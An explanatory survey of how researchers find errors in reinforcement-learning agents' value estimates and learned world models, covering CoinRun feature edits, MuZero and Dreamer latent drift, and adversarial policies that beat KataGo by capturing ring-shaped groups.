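Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. The second edit was similarly specific, except that collisions with right-moving enemies also rose eightfold. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can turn around, so some of the enemies the agent hit had probably been moving left when it should have reacted.

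This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, because the edit tested a specific prediction on thousands of new levels. Removing the feature would have changed little if it had merely accompanied the real buzzsaw detector, and the agent would have died from many causes if the edit had damaged the network in general. The agent also played on ordinary game images rather than blurred ones, although the edit does put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

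The last row shows how much the interface missed. If the edit had removed all the information about buzzsaws, failures should have risen to about 32%, but they rose only about 39% of the way there. Repeating the edit got them about halfway before it began to harm the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore also detect buzzsaws in ways the researchers hadn't found.

The test also measured deaths, which depend on the policy. It confirms what the features detect, but not the value attributions or the two hallucinations. Running the buzzsaw-edited network on the frame with the crouching agent would have been an easy way to check one of the hallucinations. If the estimate had stayed near 94%, that would have shown that the buzzsaw feature was the cause.

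### Dependence on varied levels

The method worked on only one layer of a network that the researchers had simplified to make it easier to read. It also needed an agent that had trained on many different levels. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents at each of seven numbers of levels, and two researchers rated how many of each agent's features made sense. Averaged over agents and raters, some of the results were:

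| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features arise when training is varied enough that the network can't memorise it. With 100 training levels, the value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level and depended on irrelevant background objects, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The interpretability ratings are rough. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

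If the pattern holds, errors will be harder to find in agents that have more of them. The agents trained on 100 levels failed more than a third of new levels, so they had the most errors, and their features were among the hardest to read.

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, next to a wall, so even training on 100,000 levels doesn't vary its position. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained similar agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end. Their value estimates also rose far more as they approached the final wall than when they saw the coin. If the agent has run past the coin and won't go back, a high estimate at the wall is a value error. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to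 ignore it.

The agent that Hilton and colleagues published also ran past the moved coins, though the altered levels came from a version of the game without the speed squares, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. Their interface had shown that coins raised the agent's value estimate. Both findings can be true, because on the original levels a coin always comes with a wall. Hilton and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network that should add 2% at the end of a level could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The estimates are the same as long as the two objects appear together.

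### Sparse autoencoders and edited observations

More recent work often replaces the factorisation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, keeps only a few active at a time, and rebuilds the activations from those. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie applied one to the last hidden layer of a network that estimates Q-values in Ms. Pacman. It turned 512 activations into 2,048 features, of which at most 50 could be active at once. About 80% of the features never activated in 1,000 test games. Others were easy to interpret, such as one that activates when Pacman is moving left along the bottom of the maze (1.05% of frames).

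Each Q-value is a weighted sum of this layer's features, so each feature's contribution is its activation times a constant, and integrated gradients are unnecessary.

Others have used the same tool to study robot failures, but in policies rather than value functions. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a robot policy's activations from 500 task attempts and looked for features linked to success or failure. Because such a link could be a coincidence, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also describes steering, an intervention that tests whether the policy uses a feature by fixing that feature at a large value while the policy runs.

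In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a value network directly, but edited its input instead of its internal features. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. The researchers changed one part of an observation at a time and checked whether the order of the value estimates matched the order the game's rules suggest.

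The agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states in which it was about to do so and made versions of each without the diamond, without the pickaxe and without either. The original state had the highest estimate in 95.61% of cases. In the same test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%, and the order was wrong in the other 810 states.

The value estimates for those 810 states may be wrong, but their unexpected order doesn't prove it. The network has no memory, so it appears to use the agent's inventory to judge how far the game has progressed. Swapping in the inventory from late in an episode lowered the estimate for both early and late observations in 89.1% of 10,000 pairs. A state without a pickaxe therefore resembles an earlier one, when the agent could still earn the reward for making the pickaxe, so a higher estimate may be a reasonable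 guess from what the network can see. Naderi and colleagues argue that this shortcut distorts the estimates, but their order alone doesn't show how far they are from the true returns.

Naderi and colleagues' clearest confirmed finding was a fault in the reward. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, and in about 72% of those cases the value estimate just before was negative. Those estimates may well have been accurate. Late in an episode few rewards remain, the agent loses points when it loses health, and lava ends the episode without a penalty. When they trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it stopped walking into lava and found diamonds more often. This Crafter result comes from one training run with the penalty and one without. Greydanus and colleagues had suspected a similar missing penalty in Ms. Pacman but did not report retraining an agent with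 one.

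## MuZero, whose model has no readable states

MuZero searches with a learned dynamics model, as the Tug of War agent does, but the nodes of its tree hold latent states instead of named quantities. To find errors in such models, some researchers compare the numbers the model predicts, such as rewards, with what happens in the real game. Others train an extra network to turn the latent states into pictures.

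### Three functions and one loss

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero as three connected neural networks. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state $z^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a predicted reward. The prediction function $f$ reads a policy and a value off any latent state:

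$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad (z^{k+1}, \hat r^{k}) = g(z^k, a_{t+k}) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

The search uses $h$ only once, at the root. Every deeper node comes from applying $g$ to the latent state above it. A node ten moves down therefore depends on ten predictions in a row, with no new observation to correct them.

To train the networks, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first moment with $h$, and feeds $g$ the actions that the agent really took for $K = 5$ steps. (Researchers call this unrolling the model.) The loss adds up the mistakes in the three outputs:

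$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) + \ell^{v}(y_{t+k}, v^k)\right] + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\ell^{r}(r_{t+k}, \hat r^{k}) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the share of visits that the tree search gave each action at that moment. The value target $y_{t+k}$ is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's value estimate after those steps. The last term of the loss discourages large weights.

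This loss doesn't include the next observation, so $g$ can output any vector that leads to the right rewards, policies and values.

### When a strange latent state is not an error

Schrittwieser and colleagues call a model value equivalent if the rewards along an imagined trajectory add up to the same total as in the real environment. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a formal definition. It uses the Bellman update, which replaces the value estimate of a state with the expected reward plus the discounted estimate one step later:

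$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

A model is value equivalent to the environment for a given set of policies $\pi$ and functions $v$ if both produce the same updates for all of them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that such a model can leave out anything that doesn't matter for the task. For example, a model of a racing game could leave out the clouds in the sky. Its latent states would then match no real screen, but every plan would be the same as if the clouds were included.

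The definition depends on which policies are in the set. A model could be accurate for every policy that brakes before a bend but wrong about what happens under one that doesn't. A planner that evaluates not braking would then get a wrong prediction.

A person reading a MuZero search tree can see the values, rewards, policies and visit counts at each node, but not which situation the node stands for. A broken game rule also doesn't necessarily indicate an error. Many MuZero trees would break the rule that nobody may place a stone on an occupied point, because the program removes illegal moves only at the root and relies on the policy network to rate them as unlikely below it. The search can also continue after the game has ended. This is part of MuZero's design, whereas in the Tug of War agent, a prediction of another turn after a base had fallen pointed to a missing check.

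We can still find errors in MuZero's model without interpreting its latent states, by checking whether its outputs follow a known rule. MuZero's training teaches it to treat the end of a game as a state that never changes, so the value should stay the same however far the search continues past that point. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested this on 500 games of Gomoku, in which the first player to line up five stones wins. They unrolled the model for 100 steps past the end of each game and compared its values with the result. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps and then got worse, which is an error by the standard MuZero was trained to meet.

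### Predicted rewards against real ones

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far trained models are from value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. (Their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for Breakout.)

They start from a state $s_t$ and a fixed sequence of $h$ actions. Played in the real environment, the sequence earns rewards $r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots$, and unrolled in the model it earns predicted rewards $\hat r^0, \hat r^1, \dots$. The value prediction error is the gap between the discounted sums:

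$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r^{k}\right|$$

Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. Suppose a sequence of eight actions earns 5 because the pole falls, but the model predicts a reward of 1 at all eight steps. Without discounting, the predicted return is 8, so the error is 3.

The formula doesn't use the value function $f$, so mistakes in $f$ can't affect the result. The test also needs no decoder, because rewards are among the few things that MuZero predicts in the same units as the real environment. The test does miss some errors. For example, if the model predicts a reward one step late, the error shows up at one horizon and almost disappears at the next.

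He and colleagues measure the error for a whole policy by averaging the gap over the action sequences the policy would produce, then taking the absolute value. Overestimates on some sequences can therefore cancel underestimates on others.

They first tested each model on the policy that had gathered its training data, which should be the easiest case. The predictions were almost exact over one or two steps, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the agent's own behaviour.

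Next they ranked every possible action sequence of length eight in Cart Pole, and of length four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three environments, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern became clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's choices had become more predictable and its data less varied.

No sensible player would try many of those unlikely sequences. Planning requires a model that is accurate for policies better than the current one, so He and colleagues also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later, better policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because policies hardly differ in reward over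 five steps. When they extended the horizon to 50 steps, the errors grew everywhere and the mismatch became more pronounced.

If the model underrates a better policy early in training, the search won't find that policy, however many simulations it runs. If the model overrates a bad policy, the agent may try it, and the new data can then correct the model.

### Search without the policy prior

The policy prior makes the search favour actions that the policy network rates highly. He and colleagues suspected that it also protects MuZero from the model's errors, because the model was trained most on those actions.

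To test this, they gave every action the same prior, which lets the search explore any action. They also scored leaves with random rollouts inside the model instead of with the value function, so that only the dynamics model could mislead the search. For comparison, they ran the same search with the real environment in place of the learned model.

| Environment | Learned model, equal priors | Learned model with the policy prior |
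|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some extent, far below the real environment | better than the policy alone, with enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | better than the policy alone, with enough simulations |
| Breakout | fails completely | no better than the policy alone |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, even with the prior, planning with the learned model improved the policy much less than planning with the real environment did.

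Hamrick and colleagues had run nearly the reverse experiment, keeping the learned value function but replacing the learned dynamics model with the real simulator. Their unguided search failed because of errors in the value function, whereas He and colleagues' failed because of errors in the dynamics model. Unguided search therefore exposes both kinds of error, which the policy prior normally hides.

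The test by He and colleagues is harsher than ordinary play, though. Random rollouts consist mostly of unlikely action sequences, where the model is worst, and MuZero normally scores leaves with its value function instead of rollouts. The failures show that the model can't support a search on its own, but we can't infer from them how many bad moves it causes in the normal agent.

A smaller measurement in Cart Pole supports the explanation more directly. After 2,000 training steps, the value prediction error along the search's simulated lines of play was lower with the policy prior than with equal priors. The prior also kept the search's visits closer to the policy's action probabilities.

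### Two paths through the latent space

None of this shows what the latent states contain. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues tried to plot them. They trained agents on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and limited the latent state to four numbers. They then projected the states from four dimensions to three using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most.

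A MountainCar state consists of a position and a velocity, so all the states fit on a flat sheet. In the latent space, the sheet appeared curved and stretched but mostly intact, although MuZero was never trained to predict position or velocity. States with low values lay at one end and states with high values at the other. Some neighbouring states on the flat sheet were far apart in the latent space, because the car can't get between them without a long detour.

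De Vries and colleagues then plotted one successful run as two paths. For the first, they encoded every real observation with $h$. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and used $g$ to predict the later states from the actions. The paths separated even though they describe the same events, and the second seemed to occupy an entirely different region. The researchers saw this repeatedly, with different agents.

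The separation alone isn't an error by the standard of value equivalence. Nothing in the loss pulls the paths together, and $f$ could compute the same values from both regions. De Vries and colleagues tested whether the agent could still act on its predictions by "blindfolding" it, so that it saw the real state only at intervals and relied on its model in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, including those whose training did nothing to keep the paths together.

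With more than ten steps between observations, most of the agents got worse. The exception had trained with an extra penalty for any distance between the predicted latent state and the encoded one, and it solved the task even with 200 steps between observations. This part of the experiment used a single run per setting. In a more careful comparison with ten runs each, the penalty made agents learn MountainCar faster, but they reached the same final score. On CartPole it brought no clear improvement.

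### Decoded boards and screens

Guei and colleagues made the latent states visible by adding a decoder, a network $d$ that turns a latent state back into an observation. They trained it together with MuZero, penalizing differences between the decoded and real observations at every unrolled step. They did this for 9x9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. For the Atari games, they also added a penalty like the one in MountainCar.

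At the root, the images decoded from familiar positions were good. In the board games the stones were in the right places. In Atari the outlines mostly matched, but there were faults such as a missing ball in Breakout and blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Images decoded from positions at the start of training, which the final agent no longer encountered, were worse in all five games.

The researchers then unrolled the model for up to 20 steps and compared the decoded pictures with the real games. In Go and Gomoku, the boards stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurry by step 20. In Atari, the mistakes came sooner, mostly in small moving objects such as the paddle, the ghosts and the ball. When they unrolled the model through a whole game, the decoded board games still followed the real ones closely, but the Atari games drifted away. The Atari games also stayed close when they unrolled the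 model for five steps, the number used in training.

The decoder turned the hidden states in part of a Gomoku search tree into boards. These matched the real boards for legal positions but were blurry for impossible ones, such as a position with a second stone on an occupied point. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value estimate still correctly favored Black. Positions past the end of the game made up more of the tree when the game was almost over and when the search ran more simulations.

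### Whether search corrects the drift

Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects the errors of the dynamics model. Their argument rests on the way Monte Carlo tree search averages the values below each action. If the true value is $\mu$ and the $i$-th estimate has an error $\delta_i$, the average of $n$ estimates is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu + \delta_i) = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

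Averaging cancels errors only if some are overestimates and others are underestimates. For example, errors of +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 average to zero, but three errors of +0.2 average to +0.2.

The researchers averaged the model's estimates over 1, 15 and 30 consecutive steps of real games and compared the errors. In Go and Gomoku, the longer averages had much smaller errors than single estimates. In Pong, the length made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's errors stay in the same direction for long stretches. The Pong errors did remain within a limited range.

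This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the "error" is the gap between two of MuZero's own estimates, one from an unrolled latent state and the other from encoding the real observation at the same moment. The gap isolates the drift of the dynamics model, but it is zero if the value function overrates a position by the same amount in both cases. The averages also follow moves that the players actually made, while a search tree contains many moves that they wouldn't make, and He and colleagues found the largest errors on those moves. The paper's mathematical argument that search still finds the best action relies on the assumption that the errors average out, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

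Playing strength is a more direct test, because a larger search should never make play worse if search corrects all the drift. Guei and colleagues' agents kept improving with more simulations in Go and Gomoku and stayed at the top score in Pong, but they got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a similar contrast between Go and Atari. Their Go agent played as well as a search using the real rules even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Their Atari scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations and then fell slightly.

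Both papers suggest that the Atari models are less accurate, which fits the decoded pictures. Neither paper includes large Atari searches that use the real game in place of the model. If the decline had disappeared in such searches, that would have confirmed that the dynamics model was responsible.

### When the decoder is wrong

A ball can be missing from a decoded Breakout screen for at least three reasons. The dynamics model may have lost track of the ball, the latent state may never have contained its position, or the decoder may have failed to draw it. The decoder failure is plausible because a four-pixel ball covers only 0.04% of a 96 by 96 image, so leaving it out adds almost nothing to the decoder's training loss.

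Guei and colleagues decoded each unrolled state alongside the latent state that $h$ produces from the real observation at the same moment, which provides a useful control. In Breakout, the ball was also missing from the pictures decoded from real observations, so its absence after 20 unrolled steps isn't evidence against the dynamics model. In Pong, the decoder drew a blurry ball from real observations, so an error that appears only after unrolling gives more reason to suspect the dynamics model.

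The accuracy of the decoded pictures also depends on the weight given to the decoder's part of the loss. Guei and colleagues trained Breakout agents with different weights. At 15 or less the pictures were mostly wrong, and at 25 or more they were much better, but the scores showed no such trend. With the extra penalty switched on for both, the agent with a weight of 1 scored 384 and the one with a weight of 25 scored 359. The wrong pictures therefore didn't reflect worse play, though the latent states may also have differed, since each weight required training a new agent.

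Another drawback of joint training is that it changes the agent being examined, because the decoder's loss pushes MuZero to store visual detail that it could otherwise drop. Guei and colleagues found that this had little effect on playing strength (the Go agent gained 89 Elo points and the Breakout score fell from 383 to 359). But an ordinary MuZero could play equally well and still keep less of the image in its latent states.

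Training the decoder afterwards on a frozen model avoids this. *Mind the Gap* (2026) did so for LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images and actions without rewards. The planner often failed, but the predicted latent states decoded into plausible images that closely resembled the real future ones. The paper therefore looks for the cause mainly in the planning, such as the choice of intermediate goals. But a plausible image is only a rough check. A decoder that has learned what real scenes look like may produce a normal scene from a slightly wrong latent state, and a misplaced small object hardly lowers the overall similarity.

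### Latent drift in Dreamer and its relatives

DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined rollouts in latent space and doesn't search before it acts. Its world model learns to reconstruct images, so it has a decoder. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared DreamerV3 with LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2. Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and values without reconstructing images.

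Their measure, latent rollout consistency, quantifies how closely the two paths that de Vries and colleagues drew agree. They unroll the model for $H$ steps and calculate how much of the variation in the encoded latent states the predicted states explain. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon. In CartPole with image inputs, over ten steps, DreamerV3 scored 63.8%, TD-MPC2 29.6% and LeWorldModel 96.7%.

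These scores are poor indicators of how well the agents performed. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities of the cart and pole raised its consistency to 80.8% but hardly changed its reward. LeWorldModel had the most consistent predictions but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state instead of images.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful only if its latent state preserves everything about the real state. This standard is stricter than value equivalence, so some of TD-MPC2's drift may affect neither rewards nor values. The test episodes also came from a random policy, which adds the problem He and colleagues found with unfamiliar actions.

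The same paper shows why reading the latent states isn't enough. The researchers planned with the real CartPole simulator and added noise to its transitions. A probe, a small network trained to read quantities such as the pole's angle from the latent state, still scored perfectly while the reward fell. They ran the probe only on encodings of real observations, so it couldn't detect a fault in the dynamics. When they put the noise in the encoder instead, consistency collapsed but the reward could stay high, so a low consistency score can be a false alarm.

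In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of five trained agents and let an outside policy, trained in the real game, play inside them. The generated games had looked consistent when the agents' own policies played, but with the outside policy, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and one model stopped responding properly to the paddle controls.

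The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's original training method, and tested it in real Pong, where returns range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

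Each row comes from one trained agent and 20 games of Pong per policy, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse in 22 to 26, depending on the agent (the researchers left out DIAMOND because of the cost).

One explanation is that the original policy and model had improved together. Whenever the policy exploited a mistake in the model, training on the next batch of real experience could correct it, but a frozen model isn't corrected. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER showed a weaker effect, Simulus didn't get worse, and STORM showed no steady trend, so this explains only part of the gap.

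They also tried to repair the fault they had seen in the pictures. They trained new world models on recorded games with an extra penalty for drawing the ball wrongly, then trained policies on the images these models generated. In four of the five designs, the average return in real Pong rose by 6 to 12 points but stayed below zero. Because those policies learned from the images, a better decoder could have produced the gain without any change in the latent dynamics. The drop to −20.9 for DreamerV3 isn't ambiguous in this way, because its new policy learned directly from the latent states.

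## Go programs and the search for positions they misjudge

A policy trained inside a frozen world model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In Go, researchers have used this effect deliberately to find positions that a particular program badly misjudges. They either train an opponent to beat the program or search through altered positions. If the trained opponent wins, the loss shows that the program's estimate was wrong, without anyone having to interpret a search tree or a heat map.

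### An opponent trained against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo uses a policy and value function learned through self-play to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and with one visit KataGo plays straight from its policy. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human from about 128 visits.

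The adversary is a smaller network of the same type as KataGo's that started with random weights. It played all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. An ordinary tree search uses the searching program's own network to predict the opponent's moves. The adversary's search instead draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network, which requires running that network but not seeing its weights.

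A random network almost always loses to KataGo, so training began against early, weak versions of the program and moved to a later version whenever the adversary won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the latest version playing without search, training continued against KataGo with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game by passing too. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them.

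Whether this counts as an error depends on the scoring rules. KataGo had trained under a computer rule set that treats every stone left on the board as alive, so a few stray enemy stones cancelled a large area that human players would have awarded to KataGo. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues object that KataGo wins these games under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was playing under the rules it had trained on. They then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost every game. A second adversary, trained against this patched version, found a weakness that doesn't depend on the scoring rules.

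### The ring

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

The second adversary builds a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game, this took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

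| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. If a 99% forecast were accurate, KataGo would lose about ten games in a thousand. At 4,096 visits, it lost 973 in a thousand.

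The adversary ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it. It therefore wins by exploiting a specific weakness in the program it targets rather than by playing better Go.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He used the same method to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. The error therefore occurs in a type of position that a person can recognise and recreate, and doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves.

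### What more search repairs

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that search corrects the misjudgment. The adversary's model of KataGo leaves out KataGo's search, so the model's predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more.

To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. They chose positions with clearly right and wrong moves and reran the search with larger budgets. KataGo found a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000, so more search does correct some of these mistakes.

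Those games came from an older adversary that had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The final adversary sets traps that take more moves to complete. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move when given a billion visits.

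Search can correct the estimate only if some of its branches go deep enough to reveal the capture. Otherwise it averages leaf estimates that all overrate the ring, so the errors don't cancel.

### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause in KataGo's activations. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The best move and the fate of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

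In layer 26 of the network, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly between the paired positions across the whole board. No earlier layer had a comparable difference. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on cyclic positions. The channels didn't stand out in a control pair whose ring was already broken in both positions.

The channels clearly respond to rings, but this doesn't show that they cause the misjudgment. Hilton and colleagues tested their CoinRun features by deleting them and counting how often the agent died. The equivalent test here would be to edit these channels and see whether KataGo saves its rings. Wang and colleagues say the root cause may lie in an earlier layer.

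David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from one stone to the next. In a ring, the information would return to where it started. The network couldn't distinguish liberties it had already counted from new ones, so it would count them again and greatly overestimate the ring's safety. This explanation fits the behaviour but remains a hypothesis.

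### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from cyclic positions he picked by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

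Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each new attack. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained a new adversary against each defended program. The compute column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the defended program's.

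| Defended program | Visits | Attack | Compute | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | cyclic, new adversary | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | cyclic, last adversary in the series | 26% | 42% |
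| Vision transformer | 65,536 | cyclic | 467% | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. More search protects KataGo better against this attack than against the cyclic attacks.

In each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had just faced, usually in more than 95% of games. This didn't protect it against rings of a slightly different shape, although a human would find all of them equally easy to handle. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original version beat the defended one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

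The transformer result is informative about the cause. Wu had proposed that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. But the transformer had the same weakness, and even the original adversary, which had never met it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. (The 467% looks worse for the attack than it is. The transformer had little training, and most of the adversary's compute went into its earlier training against KataGo.)

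Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is why KataGo overestimates the safety of rings of stones. If both players make this mistake, neither tries to capture a ring, so the training games rarely include the captures that would correct it.

This possibility also makes it less clear that the estimate is a value error. KataGo's value function was trained to predict the results of self-play, and a 99% estimate could be accurate for a game in which neither side detects the danger. Playing out the cyclic positions with KataGo on both sides would show whether it is. Either way, the estimate is wrong for the game KataGo is actually playing.

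The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how KataGo networks from 2025 and 2026 would do. Testing a newer network against the published adversaries wouldn't be enough, because the earlier repairs also stopped the old adversaries but failed against newly trained ones.

### Two meaningless stones

Training an adversary takes a lot of computation, about 2,200 days on a single V100 graphics processor for the cyclic one. Lan and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. It takes positions from recorded games and adds one or two stones that shouldn't matter, for example deep inside territory that one player already controls.

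To check that the stones don't matter, they used an "examiner", KataGo with 800 search simulations. Let $V$ be the examiner's estimated chance of winning and $v$ that of the program under test. For an original position $s$ and an altered position $s'$, the attack on the value estimate succeeds if

$$|V(s)-V(s')| \le 0.1 \qquad |v(s)-V(s)| \le 0.15 \qquad |v(s')-V(s')| \ge \eta$$

The first condition requires the examiner to rate the two positions about equally, and the second requires the program to be roughly right about the original position. The third requires the program to make a large error after the change, with the threshold $\eta$ set to 0.5 or 0.7. If the examiner's estimate goes from 0.80 to 0.78 and the program's goes from 0.80 to 0.05, the error is 0.73 and the attack succeeds at either threshold.

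The examiner is slow, but the conditions imply that $|v(s')-V(s)|$ is at least $\eta - 0.1$. Checking this inequality rules out more than 99% of candidates without running the examiner on the altered position.

In 94% of 99 recorded games, Lan and colleagues found an altered position where the value estimate of KataGo's network, without search, was wrong by at least 0.7. In 82%, they found one where its preferred move lowered the position's value by at least that much. KataGo was the strongest of the four programs they tested, but its value estimates were more vulnerable to attack than those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. With enough simulations, search made the attack on the value estimate less successful. On 19 of the games, with $\eta = 0.5$, the attack succeeded in every game without search, in 89% with 25 simulations and in 58% with 50.

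These percentages are the share of games in which the search found at least one failure, not the rate at which KataGo misjudges such positions. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions. For the 94% figure, the search ran KataGo's network on an average of about 45,000 positions per game.

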